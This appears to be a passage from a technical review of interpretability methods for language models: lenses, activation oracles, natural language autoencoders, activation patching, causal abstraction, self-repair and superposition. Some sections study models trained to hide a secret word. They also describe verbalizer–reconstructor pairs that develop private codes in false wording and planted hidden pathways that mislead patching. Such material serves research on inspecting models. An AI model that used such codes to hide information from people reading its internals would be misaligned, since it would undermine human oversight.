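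The part of an activation that lies in the J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance, so most of what the stream contains has no translation by this method. But the small part matters for what the model says. The researchers asked Claude to think of a sport, found "Soccer" in the lens, and replaced its vector with the one for "Rugby", after which Claude answered "Rugby". In similar trials over 14 categories, swapping lens vectors put the new word among the model's five likeliest outputs 88% of the time. They then took a fuller representation of each concept and split it in two. The part inside the J-space, with 6–7% of the variance, succeeded in 59% of trials, while the much larger remainder succeeded in 5%. (The paper's wider claim, that the J-space resembles a global workspace in the brain, depends on further experiments.)

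A lens vector stands for a single token, which is a serious restriction. Many models split numbers into digits, so "twenty-two" may have no vector even if the model represents it as one concept. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* addresses this problem.

### An independent replication

Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, built a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Swapping lens vectors changed what the model reported, but only weakly. The team replicated the paper's results on multilingual text and typos but not those on poetry and arithmetic, perhaps because the model was less capable or because the team had made mistakes. When a question took two steps, such as naming the capital of the country that makes champagne, swapping the answer ("Paris") always worked better than swapping the intermediate step ("France"), so these tests give no evidence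 that the model used France to get to Paris. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy, and the paper's own experiments persuade him that models do store intermediate steps in this way.

The team also made a new finding about Chinese tokens in Qwen's vocabulary that each encode a whole phrase. Tokens meaning "what does this mean" appeared when the model read ambiguous sentences, such as the possible opening of a poem. Suppressing them made the model less likely to recognise puns and rhymes. These preliminary results suggest that a lens for an English vocabulary misses concepts because English has no single token for them.

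Making the lens takes little computation. Ten prompts of 128 tokens work almost as well as a thousand, according to Nanda. Each prompt requires one backward pass, the procedure that computes derivatives, for each dimension of the stream. With ten prompts and a stream of 4,096 numbers, that is about 41,000 passes. Nanda's team made a lens for a model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour on eight processors, using four prompts.

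Nanda expects many false positives, both from errors in the method and from people misreading the words it produces. He would not be surprised if the method failed to help in any given investigation, and he recommends it more for generating hypotheses than for confirming them. A word like "reward" in the lens's output could mean several things, and there is no surrounding sentence to show which is meant.

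### Asking questions about an activation

Verbalizers supply that sentence. In 2024 Pan and colleagues trained language models to answer questions about activations, and Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on a wider range of tasks. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study with some additional training. Its prompt gives the number of the layer that the activations came from, a row of question marks as placeholders, and then a question, such as whether the text is positive. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add an activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own state $h_i$ at each placeholder:

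$$h'_i = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}.$$

The rescaling gives the added vector the same length as the state it is added to, so activations from different layers all have a similar strength.

The oracle was trained on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about the instructions a model had received, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting up to 20 tokens just before or after the activations. The last task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples. Training took 10 processor-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 for one with 70 billion.

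The best test of an oracle uses information that appears nowhere in the text. Karvonen and colleagues took 20 models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. Neither the prompts nor the oracle's training revealed the words. The oracle named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. In a different task, models followed an instruction that appeared in the prompt only in encoded form, and the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52%.

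### Describing an activation without a question

An oracle's user still has to ask something, and the question can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the question. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbalizer receives one activation $h$ and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training makes the error

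$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2$$

as small as possible, where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's attempt. The idea is that a description must contain a lot of information about the activation if someone can rebuild the activation from it.

A verbalizer writes nonsense if it has never received an activation as input, so the researchers first trained both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation. In the main stage, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation. The reconstructor learns to reproduce the original activation through ordinary supervised learning. The verbalizer learns through reinforcement learning. Its reward is $-\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2$, so descriptions that lead to smaller reconstruction errors become more likely.

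The researchers measured progress as the fraction of variance explained,

$$1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2},$$

which is 0 for always guessing the average activation $\bar h$ and 1 for perfect reconstruction. It rose from 0.3–0.4 after the summaries to 0.6–0.8 at the end. The descriptions also became more informative. On five tests where the researchers knew something that the activation ought to contain, such as a user's occupation, scores improved during training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, accuracy for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

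The case for NLAs is strongest when investigators don't know what to look for. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began. An investigator would have been unlikely to think of asking about that. The drawback is that NLAs require a lot of computation. Training one for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 processors. NLAs also write hundreds of tokens about every activation, so it is impractical to cover a transcript of more than about ten thousand tokens.

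### What a translator could have guessed

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five of their tests. This is the main objection to verbalizers. Anyone can read the prompt without a special tool, so a verbalizer's description is useful only if it contains privileged information, meaning facts about the model that its inputs and outputs don't show.

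Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this on questions that earlier researchers had used to evaluate verbalizers, such as which currency a country uses. A verbalizer trained by Pan and colleagues' method averaged 64% when reading Llama's activations, and Llama averaged the same when it read only the text. With Ministral, the verbalizer averaged 61%, compared with 68% for reading the text. The researchers then trained a separate model to reconstruct the prompt from the activations and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama, which matched the verbalizer in most categories. A verbalizer could therefore do well on these questions by recovering the prompt and answering from it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this the text-inversion confound and says that it makes oracles hard to evaluate.

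A second experiment tested the verbalizer on facts that only the model under study had learned. Li and colleagues trained this model on biographies of invented people. When each person's attributes matched what their name suggested, the verbalizer got 72% of home countries right. It got 3% right when the researchers shuffled the attributes between people, and none when the attributes were fantasy, although the model under study had learned them. The researchers also trained the verbalizer, but not the model under study, on the fantasy biographies. The verbalizer then named the correct favourite food 45% of the time, from activations that could not have contained it.

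These results discredit the older benchmarks, but they cover models of about 8 billion parameters and verbalizers with fairly narrow training.

Karvonen and colleagues' oracles had broader training, and they recovered secret words that they could not have learned from the prompt or their own knowledge. This is evidence of privileged information, although the oracles were still wrong about four times in five.

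Other tests of oracles have gone badly. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a LessWrong forum post, describes an oracle that predicted whether a model was about to answer A or B from the tokens immediately before the answer, with an AUROC of 0.55, barely above chance. The oracle also gave made-up numbers when asked for the result of a sum. It answered some questions more readily without any activations than with them, so a confident answer is not evidence that it used the activations.

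The best evidence for NLAs comes from Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book, or an essay writer's native language. For almost all 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the document. So the descriptions contained more than Qwen could report from the text. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so a more capable reader could find the clues there. The verbalizer was also first trained on summaries by a stronger model, Sonnet 4.6, and may have learned some skill at guessing from them.

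### Whether a good reconstruction makes a description true

NLA descriptions contain many false statements about the text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of these errors stayed roughly flat during training. General themes are more reliable than details. A description of a passage about Korean historical records might correctly identify the subject but name a source the passage never mentions. Claims that recur at several neighbouring positions are also more likely to be true.

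Reconstruction does little to discourage such errors, because a false detail doesn't make the reconstruction worse if the reconstructor doesn't use it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested 1,517 specific claims from a publicly released NLA by changing each one to a false alternative and measuring whether the reconstruction got worse. It got worse for only about 2% of the claims. The true share is probably higher, since the test often failed to detect even a topic that the activation was known to encode. Still, the reconstruction clearly depended far more on the gist than on the details.

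A verbalizer and reconstructor could also develop a private code, in which false wording carries information that only the reconstructor can decode. Dingeto found such codes in all five standard training runs on small artificial examples. A reconstructor that had not trained with the verbalizer made much less use of the false wording in the same descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of codes in their own NLAs. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely harmed reconstruction, which rules out codes based on word choice or order, but a paraphrase would preserve codes made of false claims. It is more reassuring that deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones.

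Researchers have tried several remedies. Bazzani and Mossing added a brief final stage of training in which another model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but doing it throughout training made them vague. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, replaced the reconstructor's single guess with a distribution of activations that fit the description. This slowed the growth of false claims while keeping the gains in usefulness. Dingeto trained the model under study to keep chosen facts easy for a probe to read, so that the probe could check the description. This works only for facts chosen in advance, which defeats much of the purpose of open-ended translation.

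Even a true description may not explain anything. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that an explanation is faithful only if the state plays the role the explanation gives it, which reconstruction doesn't test. A description could be right that an activation represents a misleading hint but wrong that the hint determined the answer. Bazzani and Mossing found that NLAs stopped improving at detecting the influence of hints after the first fifth of training. They also cite Karvonen, Ong and colleagues' *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), in which NLAs and several other techniques were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

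To test what role a hidden state plays, researchers have to change it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", which Opus 4.6 normally completes with "rabbit". The NLA's description of the model's activation at the end of that first line already mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description to mention a mouse instead, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the activation. When the edit was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the model usually ended the line with "mouse" or "house", although the result was clean only about half the time.

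## The case for changing hidden states and watching the effect

The rabbit experiment was an intervention. Supporters of interventions argue that only they can show what information a network uses, because a probe or a description can be accurate about information that the rest of the network doesn't use.

Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, base this argument on interventionism, a view of causation from the philosophy of science. On this view, X is a direct cause of Y if some change to X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. Neural networks suit this definition unusually well because a researcher can change one number among millions and rerun the same input. The methods differ mainly in what replaces the original value.

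### Removing a component

An ablation removes a component's contribution or replaces it with an uninformative value. The simplest version, zero ablation, sets the component's output to zero. In the two-input network from the earlier sections, with inputs 3 and 4, zeroing the sum $s$ changes the output from 14 to 0.

But zero can sometimes carry information. If the network normally received inputs that added up to about 100, a sum of zero would be very unusual, and in a larger network the later layers might respond to that. Mean ablation replaces the component's value with its average over a set of prompts. This removes whatever varies between those prompts and keeps whatever they share, so the choice of prompts matters. Resample ablation uses the component's value on another prompt, which is at least a value the network really produced.

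Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all three on one scale. Take a true statement and a false version of it, and let $a$ and $a'$ be a neuron's activations on the two, with midpoint $m$. Replacing the neuron's activation on the true statement with the value $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(v - m)}{a - a'}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its value for the false statement. Suppose the activation is 10 for the true statement and 4 for the false one, so the midpoint is 7. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, which is a dose of about −2.3, far past the value for the false statement. Mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over all prompts. If that average is 8, the dose is about 0.33, which leaves a third of the signal in place. Two researchers who both say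 they removed this neuron could therefore get different results.

### Copying activations from one run to another

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the network into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example of finding where a model recalls that the Colosseum is in Rome. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrite one activation with the saved one, and check whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Repeating this for every component shows where in the network the landmark affects the answer.

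The pair of prompts determines what the experiment can find. The two landmark prompts share a language, a grammatical form and a type of answer, so patching between them won't reveal the components that handle these features. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would show where the model represents the language.

In the toy network, inputs 5 and 4 produce the hidden state (9, 1), and inputs 3 and 4 produce (7, −1). Patching $s$ from the first run into the second changes the second run's hidden state to (9, −1) and its output from 14 to 18. Patching $d$ instead changes the hidden state to (7, 1) and leaves the output at 14.

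In a language model the effect is usually a matter of degree. Researchers often measure it with the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right token minus its score for a chosen wrong one, before the softmax. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, normalise it using a clean prompt, on which the model gives the right answer, and a corrupted prompt, in which some key words have changed:

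$$\text{score} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

If the logit difference is 3.0 on the clean prompt, −1.0 on the corrupted one and 2.0 after patching, the score is (2 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.75, so the patch restored three quarters of the lost performance. The score exceeds 1 if the patch raises the logit difference above its clean value, and falls below 0 if the patch lowers it below its corrupted value.

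Researchers can patch in either direction. Denoising copies a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the original was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two methods can give different results. Suppose a component works only when both A and B are correct. Noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising either one achieves nothing because the other is still wrong. If A or B alone is enough, denoising either one restores the behaviour but noising either one has no effect, so a researcher who only tried noising would conclude that neither matters.

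Ordinary patching affects everything later in the network. Path patching lets the change reach only one chosen component, which helps distinguish cases that otherwise look the same. For example, head A might influence the output only through head B, or it might do so directly while B amplifies the effect. Patching the direct path from A to the output changes the output only in the second case.

### Approximate patching and steering

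Patching every component separately is slow in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from derivatives:

$$\text{effect} \approx (a_{\text{source}} - a_{\text{destination}}) \cdot \frac{\partial\,\text{metric}}{\partial a}.$$

One backward pass gives the derivative for every component. In the toy network, the derivative of the output with respect to $s$ is 2, so the estimate for the patch above is (9 − 7) × 2 = 4, which is exactly right because the network is linear. In a nonlinear network, the estimate can be badly wrong. If a neuron outputs zero for any negative input and its input is currently −1, the derivative is zero, so the method predicts no effect even for a patch that would raise the input to 5. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) lists this kind of mismatch as a known failure, along with positive and negative effects that cancel out. It also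 cites a method that uses a few exact patches to correct the other estimates.

Steering adds a vector to the hidden state, $h' = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A common choice for $v$ is the average activation on one kind of prompt minus the average on another. In the toy network, adding 3 to $s$ raises the output by 6. Researchers use steering to test what a direction does and to control a model. Control is the easier goal, because a direction that reliably changes the behaviour is useful even if the hidden state would never move along it without steering.

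### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

The best-known result of this approach concerns GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers and 12 attention heads per layer. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how the model continues sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, Mary. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average.

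A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that appear twice and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found attention heads that do roughly this. They worked backwards from the output, using path patching to replace each head's direct effect on the output with its effect in a sentence containing three unrelated names. Three late heads contributed most to the right answer. At the last word of the prompt, these "Name Movers" had an average of 59% of their attention on Mary.

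The researchers suspected that Name Movers copy whatever name they attend to, so they calculated what each would write if it attended only to one name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Wang and colleagues next investigated why the Name Movers attend to Mary and not John. By path patching into the Name Movers' queries, they found four earlier heads, and replacing those heads' contribution moved the Name Movers' attention towards John. They called them S-Inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, John. The heads carry two signals, one for which name is repeated and one for where it first appeared, and the position signal matters more. With further patching, they traced the position signal back to heads that detect repetition. The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

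| Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous Token | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate Token | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | Signal the same repetition by attending to the word after the first "John" |
| S-Inhibition | Carry that signal to the end of the prompt and turn the Name Movers away from "John" |
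| Name Mover | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | Attend to "Mary" and lower its score |
| Backup Name Mover | Take over the copying if the Name Movers are ablated |

A list of heads that matter might still leave out much of the mechanism, so Wang and colleagues tested their circuit $C$ in three ways. To test faithfulness, they ran $C$ with every other head mean-ablated and compared its average logit difference, $F(C)$, with that of the full model, $F(M)$. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. But they left the MLPs in place, and the model can't do the task at all without the MLPs that come after the first layer.

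A circuit can be faithful and still miss a backup. If two separate circuits each solve the task, either one passes the faithfulness test alone. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to respond alike when researchers remove any set of heads $K$ from both, so that

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

is always small. It was small when the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit clearly leaves out something that the model can use.

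Minimality means that every head is needed. To test this for each head, the researchers looked for a set of other heads whose removal would reveal its contribution. Every head passed, though some changed the logit difference by only about 1%.

A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads had a faithfulness gap of 0.1, so it looked better than the full circuit on that test alone. Removing random sets of heads showed that it was less complete. A circuit can therefore recover most of a model's performance and still leave out parts of the mechanism.

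The circuit also helped the researchers predict when the model would fail. If the model works by detecting repeated names, repeating Mary as well as John should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated John. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

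This work took a lot of manual effort, and Conmy and colleagues automated part of it in 2023. Their algorithm starts from the output and tries removing one connection at a time by patching in a corrupted activation. If the model's output probabilities barely change, the connection stays out. The remaining connections form the proposed circuit. Researchers then judged automated methods against the heads that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. A later section covers such benchmarks.

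### Testing a whole algorithm

Causal abstraction tests whether a network implements a particular algorithm. The researcher writes the algorithm down, proposes which part of the network's hidden state corresponds to each variable, and then checks whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

For the toy network, the algorithm might be "compute $S = x_1 + x_2$, then output $2S$", with $S$ aligned to $s$. The researcher tests this alignment with an interchange intervention, using a base input, such as (3, 4), and a source input, such as (5, 4). In the algorithm, the researcher copies the value of $S$ from the source run into the base run, and in the network does the same with the activation aligned to $S$. Both then output 18. If the researcher had aligned $S$ with $d$ instead, the algorithm would still output 18 but the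 network would output 14. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the algorithm and the network give the same output after the intervention.

In a large network, a variable may be spread over many neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) deals with this by learning new coordinates for the hidden state. In the notation of Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, the patched state is

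$$\hat{h} = \mathcal{A}^{-1}\big((I - D)\,\mathcal{A}(h_{\text{base}}) + D\,\mathcal{A}(h_{\text{source}})\big),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ converts to the new coordinates and $D$ selects the ones that are supposed to hold the variable. Training adjusts $\mathcal{A}$ until the patched network gives the algorithm's answer as often as possible, and leaves the network's own weights alone. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), for example, uses DAS in a study which concludes that the language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts with ordinary base-10 addition.

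Causal abstraction makes a claim precise enough for an experiment to refute, which is an improvement on describing a head's job in words. But *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that interchange intervention accuracy compares only the final outputs and ignores the algorithm's other variables and structure. More than one algorithm can therefore pass the test, as later proofs about alignments will show. DAS also searches for a patch that produces the expected answer, so it may find one that works for the wrong reason.

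### When other components compensate

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over the copying. This is called self-repair, and it is awkward for the view that ablation reveals importance. The Name Movers are central to the task in the intact model, yet removing them hardly changes the result. (Neuroscientists meet a similar problem with brain lesions.)

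*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found self-repair in models trained without dropout, which Wang and colleagues had guessed was its cause. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found self-repair across several model families when single heads were ablated on ordinary training text. The repair was usually partial, varied a lot between prompts and sometimes overshot. The causes included the final normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream when a contribution disappears, and a small number of neurons that normally counteract the head's output but do so less when the head is removed.

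Ahmad and colleagues argue that opposition of this kind explains most of the effect. They varied the dose $\lambda$ applied to the one or two neurons that carried over half of a model's true-or-false judgement, and measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the judgement. For 68 of them, the contribution followed a straight line,

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

Suppose a component has an "own" value of 0.5 and $\gamma = -2$. In the intact model, where $\lambda = 1$, it contributes −1.5, so it works against the answer. When a researcher removes the signal, its contribution rises to +0.5. Intermediate doses show that the component responds steadily across the whole range, but the two endpoint measurements alone would make it look like a backup that had switched on. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the responses at other doses with a median error of 9% of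 each component's range.

Fifty-two of the 68 were counterweights like this one, and the other 16 reinforced the signal. In the indirect object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights. These results may not generalise far, since the researchers chose the 81 components for having weights that favoured or suppressed words for truth and falsity.

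How directly the components respond to one another is also unclear. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that the backup response in the small model Pythia-410M grew as ten heads were removed one at a time, which fits a graded response. But cutting only the direct connections from the removed heads to the backups did not reproduce the effect, so other routes must be involved.

Researchers can also use self-repair to find backup components. The method in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes the main circuit, looks for components that have become important, and adds them to the explanation. An explanation of a network with backups then has to cover how the model behaves after damage as well as when it is intact.

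### How the choice of corruption and metric changes the result

In 2022, Meng and colleagues used a form of patching to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject, such as "The Eiffel Tower", and found that restoring a group of middle MLP layers had a large effect. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment but replaced the subject with a similar one, such as "The Colosseum", instead of adding noise. The clear peak in the effect around layer 16 mostly vanished. Across their settings, adding noise gave peaks two to five times as high as replacing the subject did.

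Researchers suspect that noise disrupts the model in ways that ordinary text never does. In the indirect object task, the Name Movers normally put 58% of their attention on the right name. With noise on the second "John", they put 26% on the right name and 21% on the wrong one. Restoring the S-Inhibition heads then recovered only about half of the normal logit difference, but it recovered the full difference when the researchers had swapped the name instead of adding noise.

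The results also depend on which word researchers corrupt. Corrupting the second "John" revealed at most one of the three Name Movers, while corrupting the first "John" and "Mary" revealed all three with almost every technique.

The choice of metric can also hide components. When the corrupted prompt has already reduced the probability of "Mary" to 3%, a head that works against "Mary" can lower it by at most three percentage points. For this reason, Zhang and Nanda missed one of the two Negative Name Movers when they measured probability, but found it when they measured the logit difference. Probability also exaggerates effects near a threshold. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They trust the logit difference most, but a patch that merely damages the model can raise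 it too, because a corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer and the damage can make the model less confident in that answer.

These are problems of experimental design, and researchers can reduce them by swapping in similar words, trying several corruptions and comparing metrics. Because of them, a single patching map deserves little trust.

### States the network never reaches by itself

Suppose the toy network receives only inputs of zero or more, so that $d$ can never exceed $s$. Copying $s$ from the run (1, 0) into the run (5, 0) gives the hidden state (1, 5). The network would never reach this state without the patch, because only the inputs 3 and −2 produce it. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) limits its formal definition to values that the model itself produces, but this doesn't rule out (1, 5), because the 1 and the 5 both come from real runs.

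The network ignores $d$ and correctly outputs 2 despite the impossible state. Grant and colleagues call such cases harmless. They prove that patching individual coordinates will eventually create unnatural states for almost any shape the natural states form. They also measured such states with three common methods, including DAS.

The researchers also show how an unnatural hidden state can mislead. In one small network, three units push the output toward class A, but real examples of class A activate only the first or the second. The researchers added the average difference between the classes to the hidden states of two examples of class B. The network switched to A for both, but for one of them it did so only because the third unit had become active, which never happens on real inputs. The experiment therefore appeared to confirm the network's usual mechanism, even though one of the switches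 depended on a different one.

Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that patching a subspace, meaning a chosen set of directions, can fail in a similar way. Suppose a network has a hidden state $(p, q, r)$ and an output of $r + 3q$, whose sign gives the answer. On real inputs, $p$ and $r$ are both 1 for one class and both −1 for the other, while $q$ is always 0, so the network decides using $r$ alone. Patching from (1, 0, 1) into (−1, 0, −1) along the direction halfway between $p$ and $q$ gives (0, 1, −1), which changes the output from −1 to 2. The patch flips the answer without changing $r$, because it uses the difference in $p$, which doesn't affect the output, to change $q$, which does. A researcher who saw only the flipped answer could wrongly conclude that the network normally uses the patched direction.

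Other researchers dispute how often this happens in practice. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested it by adding hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways did nothing on the test prompts, but an unusual internal state could activate them. The researchers then switched the pathways off to see exactly which successful patches had depended on them.

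DAS readily found these pathways. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81–100% of its successes relied mainly on them when the pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. On the same task, the two standard measures of how far a patched state lies from natural ones were worse than chance at detecting misleading patches (AUROCs of 0.21–0.46), because those patches tended to lie closer to natural states than the genuine ones did.

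Liu and Chen had more success with a detector that examines later neurons. It holds these neurons within the ranges they have in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears. It identified the misleading successes with an AUROC of 0.82–1.00 when individual neurons left their normal range, but only 0.39–0.70 on the three larger models when just the combination of neurons was unusual. A more elaborate version did better in some of these cases, but not reliably.

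The results for the unmodified models are more reassuring. At most 0.8% of successes with standard interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. The main exception was a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B, where 49 of 154 successes looked suspicious after the researchers barred DAS from the most obvious directions. But in the models with planted pathways, the same check caught at most 2.6% of the misleading patches that used unusual combinations, so a low rate here is little evidence that such patches are rare.

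Researchers have also tried to prevent the problem. Grant and colleagues added a term to DAS training that pulls each patched state towards the average of natural states with the same variable values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this made the patched states more natural without reducing accuracy. Liu and Chen instead penalised unnatural activity in later layers. Nearly all DAS successes on the "he" or "she" task in GPT-2 had relied on the planted pathways, and the penalty cut that share to under 5%. Neither remedy guarantees that a patch uses the network's normal mechanism.

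Another reply is to measure how much each experiment disturbs the activations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did this for Gemma 3. After steering, patching or adding noise, the activations had 0.91–1.10 times their original length, while natural activations differed from one another by factors of 0.90–1.11. General disruption would not explain why the effect on the model's stated confidence was specific to one of several positions in the text, since the disturbance was about equally large at all of them.

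### Effects that may not add up

Patching one component at a time can miss how components interact. Suppose an output is $a + b + ab$, and both $a$ and $b$ are 0 in the original run. Raising either one alone to 1 gives an output of 1, which suggests that raising both would give 2, but the $ab$ term makes it 3.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, measure the discrepancy with four runs:

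$$T = Y(u, v) - Y(u, 0) - Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0).$$

Here $Y$ is the output, $u$ and $v$ are the replacement values for the two components, and 0 means a component keeps its original value. In the example, $T = 3 - 1 - 1 + 0 = 1$. If $T$ is zero, replacing one component has the same effect whether or not the other is replaced.

The number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of components. A polynomial of degree three in two variables, one for each component, has 10 coefficients. If the components are linked by straight-line relationships, patching them one at a time can determine only 7 combinations of these coefficients, leaving 30% of the possibilities untested. With five components, the polynomial has 56 coefficients and patching determines 16 combinations, leaving 71.4% untested.

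Kadu and colleagues tested for large interactions in a real network, using the indirect object circuit. In a typical run, changing an S-Inhibition head altered a Name Mover's effect by only 2.62% of its usual size, although the largest deviation within a run was typically 17.4%. A second experiment on 24 new prompts also found small deviations. The researchers held the Name Mover's output fixed, so the results support adding the two heads' direct effects together but don't test how S-Inhibition heads redirect the Name Movers' attention.

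### Finding a fact and editing it

In 2023, Hase and colleagues found that patching experiments were almost no help in choosing the best layer to edit when changing a fact in a model. Edits often worked well in layers where the patching results suggested that the fact was not stored. Meng and colleagues had earlier edited facts in the MLP layers that their patching experiments highlighted, reasoning that the best place to change a fact should be where the model stores it.

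In the toy network, for example, someone who wanted the output to be three times the sum could change the final multiplier from 2 to 3, or change the weights that produce $s$ from 1 to 1.5. Both edits work, but only the first changes the step where the network doubles the sum. Patching tests which activations carry information in a given run. It doesn't test which weights can be changed to produce a new result, so a developer who wants to correct a model has to test the edit itself, including its side effects.

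## The case for breaking the network into features and circuits

Before changing a hidden state, a researcher has to decide which part of the network to change. Wang and colleagues chose whole attention heads, which turned out to have recognisable functions in their task. But large components such as heads and MLP blocks do many unrelated things across ordinary text, as Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Circuit Tracing*. Supporters of decomposition think researchers can understand the mechanisms once they find the right parts. They look for features, which are properties the network represents, and circuits, which are connected features that carry out one identifiable computation.

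Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to things with no apparent connection. For example, one neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If most neurons were like this, a circuit diagram with single neurons as its parts, the obvious choice, would explain very little.

### Three features in two dimensions

For years the leading explanation was superposition, the storing of more features than there are neurons by means of overlapping directions. Suppose a network has only two neurons but needs to represent three features. It can give each feature a direction in the plane:

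$$f_1 = (1, 0), \qquad f_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad f_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right).$$

The directions are 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −0.5. The hidden state $h$ is the sum of the directions of the active features. A later component reads a feature back by taking the dot product of $h$ with that feature's direction and replacing any negative result with zero.

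If only feature 1 is active, the scores are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which become the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. If features 1 and 2 are both active, the scores are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each active feature reads 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are active, their directions cancel and every score is zero.

The scheme therefore works well only when features are rarely active together. If each of the three features is independently active on 1% of inputs, two or more are active together on about 0.03% of inputs. The network makes some errors on those inputs, but it represents three features with two neurons. This tradeoff is much better in larger networks, because two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a dot product of only about 1/64 in size.

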